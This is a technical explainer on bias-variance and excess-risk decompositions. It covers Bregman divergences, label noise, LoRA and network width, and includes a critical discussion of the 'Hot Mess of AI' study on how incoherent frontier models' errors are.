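### Which losses have an additive decomposition

Cross-entropy and squared error have an exact split, and misclassification error does not. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, worked out what separates them. Let ℓ(t, y) be the loss of prediction y when the label is t. The loss has an additive decomposition (Heskes calls it "clean") if, for every distribution of labels T and every independent distribution of predictions Y,

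E[ℓ(T, Y)] = E[ℓ(T, t\*)] + ℓ(t\*, y\*) + E[ℓ(y\*, Y)].

The central label t\* is the prediction with the smallest average loss over the labels, so it is the Bayes predictor. The central prediction y\* is the label that minimises the average loss over the networks. The noise depends only on the labels, and the variance depends only on the networks. Heskes proved that no other order of the arguments works for asymmetric losses such as the KL divergence.

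#### Bregman divergences

A Bregman divergence starts from a smooth, strictly convex function F, whose graph curves upwards everywhere. The loss is the height of the graph at t above the tangent line drawn at y:

D_F(t, y) = F(t) − F(y) − F′(y)(t − y).

For a convex function F, the Bregman divergence F(t) − F(y) − F′(y)(t − y) is never negative, because a convex curve never lies below its tangents. F(y) = y² gives t² − y² − 2y(t − y) = (t − y)², the squared error. For probability vectors, F(y) = Σ yₖ ln yₖ gives the KL divergence, with the gradient of F in place of F′.

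Multiplying out the definition shows why the split works:

D_F(t, y) = F(t) − t·F′(y) + [y·F′(y) − F(y)].

The product t·F′(y) is the only term in the loss that contains both the label t and the prediction y. When labels and networks are independent, the average of this product is the average label times the average of F′(y). The central label is therefore always the ordinary mean, and the central prediction is the y\* for which F′(y\*) equals the average of F′(y) over the networks. For squared error, F′(y) = 2y, so y\* is the mean prediction. For the KL divergence, F′(y) = ln y + 1, so we average the logarithms of the predictions, exponentiate, and normalise.

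Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof of the decomposition for every loss of this kind. Pfau wrote the paper in 2013 and kept it on a personal website, where it became widely cited, before posting it formally in 2025. In the 2025 version, Pfau credits essentially the same theorem to 2005 work on scoring probability forecasts.

#### Why no other loss qualifies

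Heskes proved the converse, that any loss with an additive decomposition must be a Bregman divergence, up to an invertible change of variables g applied to both label and prediction. The theorem assumes that the loss is continuous and never negative, that it is zero exactly when label and prediction are equal, and that both come from the same set of possible values. For example, g = ln turns the squared error into (ln t − ln y)². If two networks predict 100,000 and 400,000 for the price of a house, the central prediction under this loss is 200,000.

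The proof starts by fixing a single label t, which removes the noise. The split then requires

average loss − variance = ℓ(t, y\*).

If the networks' predictions change slightly without changing y\*, the right-hand side stays the same, so the average loss must change by the same amount as the variance, whatever the label is.

Absolute error, |t − y|, fails this test. Suppose three networks predict 0, 1 and 5. The central prediction is the median, 1. If the third network predicts 6 instead, the median stays at 1 and the variance rises by 1/3. The split then requires the average loss to rise by 1/3 as well. It does for a label of 0, but for a label of 10 it falls by 1/3.

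Heskes showed that passing this test for every label and every small change forces the loss into the form

ℓ(t, y) = h₁(y)·h₂(t) + H₃(y) + H₄(t).

The label and prediction may interact only through a product of a function of the label and a function of the prediction, as in the expanded Bregman formula. If the loss must also be non-negative, and zero only when t = y, the only possible losses are Bregman divergences and their transformed versions.

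It follows that squared distance, after a change of variables, is the only symmetric loss with an additive decomposition. This excludes every loss that is a true distance, since squared distance violates the triangle inequality. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but those from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 sum to only 2. Heskes counts misclassification error among the excluded losses. The derivative argument does not obviously cover it, because it is not a continuous function of a numerical prediction, but another result in the paper excludes it without derivatives. If a split exists, its central label and central prediction must be the two minimisers defined above. For misclassification these are the Bayes class and the main prediction, and with them the terms summed to 1.6 when the error was 0.56.

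The Bregman form is necessary for an additive decomposition but not always sufficient, because the decomposition also depends on the set of allowed predictions. The α-divergences, a family between the KL divergence and its reverse, decompose additively when the class scores can vary independently, but not when the scores must sum to one. The KL divergence still decomposes under this constraint because of the division by the normalizer Z.

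#### Relaxing the conditions

Several of Heskes's conditions can be loosened without much change. For example, the loss can be zero somewhere other than t = y if relabelling one of the arguments moves the zeros back to t = y, as when a dataset codes its labels with the opposite sign.

Labels and predictions can also come from different sets. Some regression networks predict both a mean and a variance, but each label is a single number. Their log-likelihood loss still splits into a bias and a variance for each observed number. However, this loss can be negative, and Heskes finds no obvious way to separate the noise from the bias.

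Margin losses are another case of unequal sets, because they depend on the product of a label, coded −1 or +1, and a real-valued score. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) gives a bias-variance split for some of them, and Heskes traces this split to a hidden Bregman divergence. One example is the logistic loss, which is two-class cross-entropy written in terms of the score. In the earlier case, the two networks' scores are their log-odds, 2.197 and 0.405, and the average, 1.301, corresponds to the central probability of 0.786.

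*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) extends the theory to predictions that are not finite lists of numbers. It does this for proper scores, which are the losses that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting the true distribution.

The theorem implies that the losses with an additive decomposition can be the ones that wrong labels distort most. Heskes notes that Bregman divergences are sensitive to outliers, and that robust losses, which limit the influence of extreme labels, therefore lack an additive decomposition. If a network gives probability 0.999 to the correct class and the test label is flipped, the cross-entropy is 6.9, while the misclassification error is 1.

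Heskes also repeats a criticism by Brown and Ali (2024) that the central prediction may be one that no single model can produce. For example, the average of many one-split decision trees is not a one-split tree. A large bias therefore does not show that the models are too simple, and a small bias does not show that a single model could do as well as the average.

### Treating the given label as the truth

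Wood and colleagues measure the bias in the cross-entropy split against the given label, which amounts to assuming that the noise is zero. With squared error, as we saw, this shortcut adds the noise to the bias. The same happens with every Bregman divergence, because Pfau proved that, for any fixed prediction s,

average loss of s on random labels = loss of s on the mean label + intrinsic noise.

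In the two-network example, using the central prediction in place of s gives a loss of 0.2407 when the observed label is positive and 1.5421 when it is negative. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these losses average 0.5010, which is the noise of 0.5004 plus the bias of 0.0006. An estimate based on the observed labels would have the right total and variance, but its bias would include the noise and be more than 800 times too large.

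Assuming zero noise does less harm when an experiment only tracks changes in bias and variance. Domingos measured both on 30 datasets and set the noise to zero because it is hard to estimate, arguing that the variation mattered more than the absolute values. This is sound for a loss with an additive decomposition, since a constant amount of noise in the bias cancels when we take the difference between two networks on the same test set, but it does not cancel in a ratio.

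### "The Hot Mess of AI"

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether capable AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. Their main result is based on "error-incoherence", which they defined as the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 when all of the error is systematic and 1 when all of it comes from inconsistency.

Their "variance" has a different meaning from the one used so far. They gave a fixed model the same question at least 30 times without retraining it, changing the random seed and, for multiple-choice questions, the worked examples in the prompt. Any effect of the particular training run therefore counts as bias, even if another run would have turned out differently.

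Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), software repair (SWE-bench) and questions about safety-related behaviour. For the multiple-choice questions, the main measure was the KL split with the geometric mean, and the frontier models gave a probability for each option. A single zero probability would make the logarithm infinite, so the researchers added a tiny constant to every probability before averaging.

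Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning in every setting. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Averaging up to 32 sampled answers from o4-mini made the variance fall roughly as one over the number of samples and did not change the bias.

Hägele and colleagues assumed that the intrinsic noise was zero, meaning that no question had a wrong or ambiguous answer key. The two-network example shows how much this assumption can matter if we treat the networks' outputs as two samples from one model. Measured against the given labels, the variance is 0.0674 out of a total error of 0.5684, or 12 per cent. If the label probability of 0.8 reflects real ambiguity in the question, the noise is unavoidable, and the variance is 99 per cent of the error that remains after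 subtracting it. If it reflects mistakes in the answer key, the error on the true labels is 0.3081, and the variance is 22 per cent of that. In both cases, label noise makes the errors look more systematic than they are.

Mistakes in the answer key could also affect the trends. On easy questions a good model makes few errors of its own, so these mistakes would make up much of its measured error and would count as bias. On hard questions they would be a smaller share. Measured incoherence could therefore rise with difficulty even if the models' own errors were equally incoherent throughout. One of the paper's comparisons is less exposed to this problem because both groups of answers were scored against the same answer keys. For each question, Hägele and colleagues split the answers at the median reasoning length. The longer answers were more incoherent, with similar accuracy.

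Hägele and colleagues report bias and variance for misclassification error but do not compute the ratio, because the variance enters with a factor whose sign depends on whether the main prediction is right. The averages over questions therefore do not sum to the error. In both case A and case B, the average bias and variance add up to 0.7, but the error in case B is 0.3, so it is unclear what the variance would be a fraction of. Hägele and colleagues write the factor as either 1 or −1, which is correct for two classes. With four answer options, Domingos's factor on biased questions lies anywhere between −1 and 0.

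Critics have focused on the claims about model size. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that the incoherence of Google's Gemma 3 models fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave the Hot Mess paper's conclusion underdetermined. One difficulty is that sorting questions by reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge.

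## Approximation and estimation error, a different split

Bias and variance describe many repetitions of a training procedure. Learning theorists more often split the excess risk of a single trained network by comparing that network with f_best, the lowest-risk network of the same architecture. The approximation error is the gap between the risk of f_best and the Bayes risk, and it depends on the architecture and the problem but not on the training data. The estimation error is the gap between the trained network's risk and that of f_best, and it arises because the network is trained on only a finite sample.

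These definitions assume that training finds f_erm, the network with the lowest training error. In practice the algorithm returns some other network f, which adds a third term, the optimisation error:

R(f) − R⋆ = [R(f) − R(f_erm)] + [R(f_erm) − R(f_best)] + [R(f_best) − R⋆],

or excess risk = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error. The intermediate risks cancel, so the split is exact for every loss, including misclassification error.

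Rosenberg (2018), in *Excess Risk Decomposition*, gives an example with a known Bayes error. The input is a random point in a square. The label is orange with probability 0.9 on one side of the diagonal and 0.1 on the other, so the Bayes error is 0.1. Rosenberg fitted decision trees to 1,024 examples. The trees split on one coordinate at a time, so they can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

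| Maximum depth | Approximation error | Estimation + optimisation error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.026 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.044 |
| 6 | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.060 | 0.062 |

The measured risks at depths 4 and 6 are too close to tell apart, given their uncertainty. With 8,192 examples, the excess risk at depth 8 fell to 0.021, lower than for any tree in the table.

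The optimisation error can be negative, because f_erm has the lowest training error but not necessarily the lowest risk. Early stopping relies on this when some of the training labels are wrong.

### How the two splits are related

Many papers and textbooks treat approximation error as another name for bias, and estimation error as another name for variance. Brown and Ali (2024) collected examples of this in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* and derived the exact relation between the two splits for squared error, cross-entropy and the other Bregman divergences. They define bias and variance over repeated draws of the training set, averaged over inputs.

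Let f̄ be the average prediction, or the central prediction for losses other than squared error. The bias is the excess risk of f̄. The variance is the amount by which a single network's expected risk exceeds the risk of f̄:

bias = R(f̄) − R⋆,

variance = E[R(f)] − R(f̄).

Adding and subtracting R(f_best) in the first line and E[R(f_erm)] in the second gives

bias = approximation error + [R(f̄) − R(f_best)],

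variance = expected optimisation error + [E[R(f_erm)] − R(f̄)].

Brown and Ali call the two brackets the estimation bias and the estimation variance. Their sum is the expected estimation error, so estimation error contributes to both bias and variance. The two splits are the same for ordinary least squares if the linear model contains the Bayes predictor, because the estimation bias and the optimisation error are then zero.

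With a ridge penalty, bias and approximation error no longer match. For example, if inputs are −1 or +1 with equal probability and the Bayes predictor is f⋆(x) = x, a network with a single weight, f(x) = wx, has zero approximation error because w = 1 gives f⋆ exactly. With eight training examples and label noise of variance 4, the least-squares weight has mean 1 and variance 4/8 = 0.5. A penalty with λ = 2 multiplies that weight by 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8, so its mean becomes 0.8 and its variance 0.32.

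| | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 0 | 0 |
| Estimation bias | 0 | 0.04 |
| Estimation variance | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Optimisation error | 0 | −0.14 |
| Bias (first two rows) | 0 | 0.04 |
| Variance (next two rows) | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Excess risk | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The network can already represent f⋆, so a larger one would not reduce the bias of 0.04. The optimisation error is negative because the penalty moves the weight away from the value with the lowest training error, which here lowers the risk.

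Bias can also be smaller than the approximation error. Suppose the input is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, f⋆(x) = x, and the predictor is a tree with one split, which can output only two values. Two trees are tied for best. One outputs 0, 1.5 and 1.5 at the three inputs, and the other outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 2. Each has an excess risk of 1/6, which is the approximation error. With a very large training set and symmetric label noise, training finds each tree about half the time. Their average outputs 0.25, 1 and 1.75, so the bias is about 1/24.

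The excess risk of 1/6 is all approximation error. It splits into a bias of 1/24 and a variance of 1/8, and more data will not reduce either. The estimation error is zero because the estimation bias of −1/8 and the estimation variance of 1/8 cancel. Brown and Ali point out that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable. The expected estimation error cannot be negative, so a negative estimation bias always comes with an estimation variance at least as large in magnitude.

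They saw the same thing in a simulation with regression trees. The bias fell to zero beyond depth 6, although the best tree of that depth still had a positive approximation error. They also proved that the estimation bias cannot be negative if the central prediction always belongs to the class, as it does for linear models with squared error. Networks of a fixed width do not meet this condition, because the average of two 100-unit networks generally needs 200 hidden units. The measured bias of a network can therefore understate its approximation error, and we can't tell by how much without knowing f_best.

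For a very large network that fits every training label, Brown and Ali take both the approximation error and the optimisation error to be about zero. The whole excess risk is then estimation error, whereas bias and variance can still differ. The estimation error is also ambiguous, because many settings of the weights have zero training error and their risks can be very different.

### Where label noise enters

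As we saw, flipping labels uniformly at a rate ρ below one half multiplies every excess risk by 1 − 2ρ. The same network is therefore f_best for both true and noisy labels, and its approximation error on true labels does not depend on ρ. The noise affects the estimation error.

Hoeffding's inequality, which Diochnos uses for results of this kind, shows by how much. The chance that a classifier's training error differs from its observed-label risk by ξ or more is at most 2exp(−2nξ²). If none of N classifiers is off by that much, the one with the lowest training error is within 2ξ of the best on observed labels, and within 2ξ/(1 − 2ρ) on true labels. To keep the estimation error on true labels below e with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

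n = 2 ln(2N/δ) / [e²(1 − 2ρ)²]

examples. Compared with clean labels, this is 2.8 times as many at ρ = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ρ = 0.4.

The estimation error can shrink faster than this worst-case bound. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) proves that the best achievable excess risk is of order (V/n)^(1/(2 − α)) for classes that contain the Bayes classifier, where the approximation error is zero. V is the capacity of the class, and α, between 0 and 1, is larger when fewer inputs have a class probability near one half. The rate improves from 1/√n towards 1/n as α goes from 0 to 1. "Noise" here means that some inputs have ambiguous classes, even if no labels are mistaken. If the true classes are certain, flipping labels uniformly with probability ρ makes every observed class probability ρ or 1 − ρ. These are close to one half only if ρ is, so the flips otherwise change the constant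 but not the exponent.

The same reasoning applies to a result for deep networks. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers under the Hard Margin Condition* (Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) studies networks trained with squared error and a penalty on the weights. It assumes that class probabilities vary smoothly with the input and stay a fixed distance away from one half. For sufficiently smooth problems, the excess misclassification error falls faster than any chosen power of 1/n. Uniform flips multiply the distance from one half by 1 − 2ρ but leave it positive, so the theorem still applies to the observed labels. The theorem holds only above a minimum sample size, which may be larger when the labels are noisy.

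### Bounds for deep networks trained on noisy labels

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning with Noisy Labels: the Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification*, bounded the excess risk of deep networks trained on uniformly flipped labels by a "statistical error" plus an approximation error. The statistical error plays the part of estimation error. They assumed that:

- the clean classifier comes from a function with smoothness τ (roughly, the number of derivatives it has);
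- a constant B limits the overall size of the network's weights;
- the loss cannot change abruptly with the prediction, which for cross-entropy means clipping the logarithm;
- training finds the network with the lowest training loss, so there is no optimisation error.

For independent examples with d input variables, and leaving out constants and the effect of depth, their revised bound has the form

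B/√n + B^(−τ/(d + 1)).

Larger weights let the network approximate the target better but increase the statistical error. The best compromise gives a bound of order n^(−τ/(2(τ + d + 1))), which shrinks very slowly when the number of input variables d is large. With τ = 2 and d = 100, a million examples only reduce the bound to 0.87 times its value at n = 1. If the inputs lie on a five-dimensional surface, 5 replaces 100 in the exponent and the factor becomes 0.18. The proof needs a linear map that flattens each patch of this surface, and strictly speaking, such a map exists only if the surface is made of flat pieces.

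Liu and colleagues also cover dependent examples, provided that examples far apart in the sequence are nearly independent. They cut the sequence into blocks of length a and compare them with independent blocks. Their statistical error shrinks like 1/√(na), which looks like a mistake. With independent data we could choose any block length, and a = n would improve the usual 1/√n to 1/n. There are only n/a blocks, so we would expect √(a/n), meaning that dependence makes learning harder.

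The noise rate does not appear in the bound. The 2025 version explains this with "noise tolerance", the claim that the network with the lowest training loss on the noisy labels also has the lowest training loss on the clean ones. This is supposed to hold for symmetric losses, whose sum over all possible labels is the same for every prediction. But the proof replaces the loss on each noisy label with its average over the random flips, which is valid for the expected loss but not for a particular training set. For example, if the training set is a single example with a flipped label, the two minimisers predict different classes.

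A corrected bound does depend on the noise. For a symmetric loss, c classes and a share ρ of wrong labels, the excess risk on true labels is the excess risk on observed labels divided by 1 − cρ/(c − 1). Dividing by this factor inflates the statistical error but leaves the approximation error on true labels unchanged. With ten classes and 36 per cent wrong labels, the divisor is 0.6, which has the same effect on the bound as keeping only 36 per cent of the examples. The exponent of n in the bound does not change.

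A 2026 revision by the same group bounds the difference in observed-label risk between the noisily trained network and the best predictor for the *clean* labels. With cross-entropy this difference can be negative, so it is not an excess risk. For example, with two classes and ρ = 0.2, a clean predictor that gives the true class a probability of 0.99 has an observed-label loss of 0.93, while the Bayes predictor for observed labels has a loss of 0.50. A network that learned the noisy distribution perfectly would therefore have a risk 0.43 below the clean predictor's.

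These bounds are informative only if B is much smaller than √n, which limits how freely the network can memorise. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, instead analysed a network chosen uniformly at random from all weight settings that fit every training label, wrong ones included. They assumed that a small network of width w and depth k can reproduce the true function. For a large network of width W and depth D, with m corrupted labels, the probability of missing the true value by more than a small tolerance is then at most of order

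W(wD + m)k/n,

up to logarithmic factors. Without corruption, this goes to zero as n grows. If a fixed share ε of the labels is corrupted, the bound is of order Wε for suitable depths, and more data does not reduce it. A bound on a probability is useful only below 1, so with 100 units per layer the share of corrupted labels would have to be under about 1 per cent.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapts a large pretrained network to a new task by adding a correction to some of its weight matrices while the original weights stay fixed. The correction is a product of two thin matrices, and its rank r limits how many independent directions it can change. Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, gives the expected error, up to constants, as

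r^(−2β) + rd/n + ρrd/n,

where d is the size of the weight matrix and β measures how well low-rank corrections can represent the task. Steele calls the terms bias, variance and noise.

The first term is approximation error, the error of the best rank-r correction, which Steele assumes falls at this rate. The other two are estimation error, since they come from the finite training set and vanish as n grows. Steele's appendix labels the first two terms "approximation error" and "estimation error". The proof never averages predictions over retrainings, so it does not compute the estimation bias, which would be part of the bias in a bias-variance split.

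Steele gets the second term by counting parameters, and the third by arguing that the network uses part of its capacity to memorise wrong labels. That argument fails when the noise is heavy: with two classes and ρ = 0.5, the labels carry no information, yet the formula's error still goes to zero with more data. The formula also omits the shift that flipped classes cause in the average label, which more data does not remove. So even for squared error, where Steele says the split is exact, the formula suits zero-mean noise better than flipped classes.

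Steele derives nothing for cross-entropy and acknowledges that the step to that loss is an interpretation. The paper uses the three terms as a guide to how the excess risk for cross-entropy scales, and concludes that the best rank falls with the noise rate whatever the loss. This conclusion calls for caution because rates do not automatically carry over from one loss to another. According to *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), having few inputs with class probabilities near one half speeds up learning for misclassification error but generally not for the logistic loss.

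The rank r that minimises the formula is proportional to [n/(d(1 + ρ))]^(1/(2β + 1)). With β = 1, 30 per cent label noise lowers this rank by only 8 per cent, for example from 8 to 7.3. Steele tried ranks 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 on a news classification task with 30 per cent noise and found that about 8 was best. This sweep could not have detected such a small change, and it covered only one noise rate.

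The evidence that low rank limits memorisation is better. On the same task, adapters of rank 2 and 4 could not fit all the noisy training labels, while those of rank 32 and 64 came close even with 40 per cent noise. But Steele left a full comparison between LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights to future work, so these experiments do not show how much of LoRA's resistance to label noise comes from its low rank.

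## How network width changes bias and variance

In most experiments, widening a network lowers its bias, while its variance first rises and then falls. Noisy training labels can make the variance rise again at large widths. Here bias and variance are averages over fresh training sets and random initializations, and the loss is squared error except in a few places that use cross-entropy.

### A linear network with an exact solution

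Yang and colleagues solved a two-layer linear network. Its first layer uses fixed random weights to map d inputs to p hidden units, and ridge regression fits the output weights. The true label is a linear function of the inputs and has variance 1. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) added noise of variance σ² to this model's training labels but not to its test labels.

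The result depends on the relative width γ = p/d, the number of hidden units divided by the number of inputs, and the relative noise κ = σ²d/n, the noise variance divided by the number of training examples per input. With 100 inputs and σ² = 4, κ is 2 for 200 examples and 0.5 for 800. The formulas describe a limit in which n grows much faster than d and p, and σ² grows in proportion to n/d, which keeps κ fixed. Because examples far outnumber hidden units in this limit, the network never interpolates. The formulas therefore don't include the error peak at the interpolation point, which comes from interactions between the random initialization, the inputs and the label noise.

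Suppose first that the ridge penalty shrinks to zero and that γ is at most 1. The p hidden units respond to only p of the d directions in input space. With this much data, the network learns the true function along those directions and contributes nothing along the others, so without label noise its expected squared error is 1 − γ, the share of the signal it misses. A given direction is visible in a share γ of random first layers. The average prediction is therefore γ times the true value, and the squared bias is (1 − γ)². The rest of the noise-free error is variance:

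(1 − γ) − (1 − γ)² = γ(1 − γ).

Label noise adds σ²p/n, as in ordinary regression with p weights, and this equals κγ. The total is

excess risk = (1 − γ)² + γ(1 − γ) + κγ = 1 − (1 − κ)γ.

At γ = 0.5 and κ = 0.5, each of the three terms is 0.25 and the excess risk is 0.75.

Until γ reaches 1, each additional hidden unit recovers 1/d of the signal and adds σ²/n, or κ/d, of noise variance. Width therefore reduces the error when κ is below 1 and increases it when κ is above 1. For κ > 1, the best network has no hidden units and always outputs zero, with an error of 1. Once γ passes 1, the hidden units respond to every direction, so the squared bias and the noise-free variance are both zero, and the error stays at κ however wide the network becomes.

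The noise-free variance is largest at γ = 0.5, when each network uses a random half of the directions. All of it comes from the random first layer, because the data are effectively unlimited. Averaging many networks trained on the same data with different first layers would remove this term and reduce the noise variance from κγ to κγ². At γ = κ = 0.5, the error would fall from 0.75 to 0.375.

In Yang and colleagues' model, the noise-free part of the variance returns to zero at γ = 1 even with a vanishing penalty, because no direction is left in which the networks can differ. This part therefore does not need regularisation to fall, although they conjectured that regularisation is what reduces variance in wide networks.

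### The ridge penalty and the final ascent

Now let the ridge penalty be λ = λ₀n/d, with λ₀ fixed. Define

S = √((1 − γ − λ₀)² + 4λ₀),

b = ½(1 − γ − λ₀ + S),

r = ½[1 − γ + ((1 − γ)² + λ₀(1 + γ))/S].

Here b is the average share of the signal that the network misses, and r is its expected squared error without label noise. The three parts of the excess risk are

squared bias = b², noise-free variance = r − b², noise variance = κ(1 − 2b + r).

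As λ₀ goes to zero, b and r both become 1 − γ for γ ≤ 1, which gives back the simple formulas. (The expression that Yang and colleagues print for the noise-free variance at γ ≤ 1 is exact only in that limit. The one above holds at every width.)

With λ₀ = 0.5 and κ = 0.5, the formulas give:

| Width γ | Squared bias | Noise-free variance | Noise variance | Excess risk | Excess risk, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
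| 0.25 | 0.711 | 0.078 | 0.051 | 0.840 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.028 | 0.272 | 0.379 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.374 | 0.397 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.449 | 0.452 | 0.500 |

The error reaches its minimum of about 0.375 between γ = 2 and γ = 3, then rises back towards κ. Xue and colleagues call this rise at large widths the final ascent. The bias falls throughout and the noise-free variance falls after its early peak, but the noise variance keeps growing. When κ is smaller, the total variance can rise, fall and rise again. With λ₀ = 0.05 and κ = 0.2, it is 0.30 at γ = 0.5, 0.18 at γ = 1.5 and 0.195 at γ = 5.

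A fixed penalty becomes weaker as the network widens, which can make width itself appear to increase the error. With more hidden units, the network can express the same function with smaller output weights, which incur a smaller penalty. A very wide network multiplies the ordinary regression solution by about c = 1/(1 + λ₀/γ), and its error is (1 − c)² + κc². The shrunken average in the earlier example is the case κ = 1/4. The error is smallest when c = 1/(1 + κ), which corresponds to γ = λ₀/κ, and any wider network shrinks the solution too little.

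If we instead choose the best penalty at each width, the ascent disappears from this model. At κ = 0.5, the lowest achievable error is about 0.46 at γ = 1 and 0.38 at γ = 2, and it approaches 1/3 for very wide networks. The same reasoning explains why a stronger penalty makes the final ascent more pronounced, which Xue and colleagues found surprising. A stronger penalty lowers the error at intermediate widths and increases the best width, but does not change the limit at infinite width.

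Exact formulas are much harder to obtain when n is comparable to d, so Xue and colleagues simulated that case with d = 100 and λ = 0.2. The final ascent appeared at n/d = 0.5, 1, 2 and 4.

### Estimating variance on real networks

Unlimited fresh training sets aren't available for real data, so Yang and colleagues randomly split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into two halves and trained one copy of the network on each. They estimated the variance at each test image as half the squared distance between the two outputs, which is right on average. With N copies, the estimate is the sum of the squared distances from the copies' mean output, divided by N − 1. Subtracting the variance from the measured risk leaves the squared bias.

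Suppose that, for a photograph of a cat, one copy of the network gives "cat" and "dog" the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the other copy gives 0.6 and 0.4. The squared distance between the outputs is 0.18, so the estimated variance is half that, 0.09. The copies' squared errors are 0.02 and 0.32, which average 0.17, leaving 0.08 for the squared bias. Computing the squared bias directly from the copies' mean output, (0.75, 0.25), would give 0.125, which is too high because the mean of two networks' outputs still has half the variance of one network's output.

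Each copy is trained on only half the data, so the estimate applies to training sets of 25,000 images. Its bias term also includes any intrinsic noise in the test labels, as in the earlier measurements by Neal and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues estimated bias and variance separately on two parts of the data to see how much chance affects the results. Averaged over widths, the bias estimates differed by 0.6 per cent between the two parts and the variance estimates by 3 per cent. This check would not reveal intrinsic noise in the bias, because that noise would be much the same in both parts.

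They had no unbiased estimator for cross-entropy. The central prediction for this loss is the normalised geometric mean of the copies' probabilities. A handful of copies lie closer to their own central prediction than to that of all possible copies, so the estimated variance is too low and the estimated bias too high. When the number of copies increased from 5 to 20, the bias curve dropped and the variance curve rose, but both kept their shape.

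### What happens as image classifiers widen

The main experiment used ResNet34, a 34-layer network for classifying images. The width w is the number of filters (small pattern detectors) in each layer of the first stage, and later stages have 2w, 4w and 8w. Yang and colleagues varied w from 2 to 64; the standard value for CIFAR-10 is 16. At each width, they randomly split the data in half three times and trained one network on each half, giving six networks. Training minimised the squared error between the output probabilities and the label vector.

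As width increased, the bias fell steadily, while the variance rose to a peak and then fell. Because the variance was small compared with the bias, the total test error fell throughout and showed no sign of the variance peak.

The total risk can take other shapes when the relative sizes of bias and variance change. If variance dominates at every width, the total rises and then falls, as it did when the researchers trained with cross-entropy loss on 10,000 images per copy. If bias dominates at small widths and variance dominates near its peak, the total shows double descent. The researchers also found falling bias and single-peaked variance in two other convolutional architectures, on CIFAR-100, and in networks with one hidden layer trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

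Label noise determines which shape appears. Yang and colleagues redrew each training label with probability 10 or 20 per cent, uniformly from the ten classes, and trained each copy of the network on 10,000 images. The variance peak grew until the test error showed double descent. This helps explain why researchers using modern architectures have often had to corrupt labels on purpose to see double descent. Redrawn labels also add bias, because they move the average label. For a network that learned the noisy distribution exactly, the earlier formula, 0.9p², gives an added bias of 0.009 at 10 per cent and 0.036 at 20 per cent.

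Unlike width, depth showed the classical trade-off. Among networks of 18, 34 and 50 layers, the deeper ones had lower bias and higher variance. The variances differed by only about 0.01, and total error usually fell because bias dropped by more than variance rose. On test images damaged by blur and similar corruptions, bias and variance both increased, and most of the extra error was bias.

### The final ascent in trained networks

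Xue and colleagues looked for the final ascent in networks that learn all their layers. They trained two-layer networks on MNIST, and ResNet34 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For the squared-error experiments they used the estimator of Yang and colleagues, with 20 subsets of MNIST and 5 of CIFAR-10. With few shuffled labels, the variance had a single peak as width increased. As they shuffled more labels, it rose, fell and rose again, as in the linear model, and the test loss rose at large widths.

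Several settings affected whether the ascent appeared. Each row of this table compares two versions of an experiment that differ in one respect. The CIFAR-10 rows are for ResNet34.

| Experiment | What differs | No final ascent | Final ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% of labels shuffled | Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% shuffled | Training images | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| MNIST, 60% shuffled | Training images | 30,000 | 3,000 |
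| CIFAR-10, 40% noise, all images | Kind of noise | Symmetric | Between similar classes |

Weight decay is the neural-network counterpart of the ridge penalty. The first three rows agree with the linear model, in which a stronger penalty deepens the dip at intermediate widths and a smaller sample raises κ. In the last row, the noise between similar classes relabeled trucks as cars, deer as horses, and cats and dogs as each other. With this kind of noise, the ascent appeared on CIFAR-10 at a noise rate of only 30 per cent. On CIFAR-100, the kind of noise made no clear difference.

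Training methods designed to resist wrong labels did not prevent the final ascent. For example, early-learning regularisation keeps a network's predictions close to a running average of its earlier ones, which slows its memorisation of wrong labels. The ascent appeared with this method on the full CIFAR-10 dataset with 40 per cent of labels shuffled, although it had not appeared without the method at 60 per cent noise and a fifth of the data. Xue and colleagues regard such methods as a strong form of regularisation, which would make this the same effect as in the first row of the table.

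The experiments used the same weight decay at every width, so they leave open whether tuning it for each width would remove the ascent in real networks, as it does in the linear model. They also define the ascent by test loss, which can rise while the error rate stays the same if the network becomes more confident in its mistakes.

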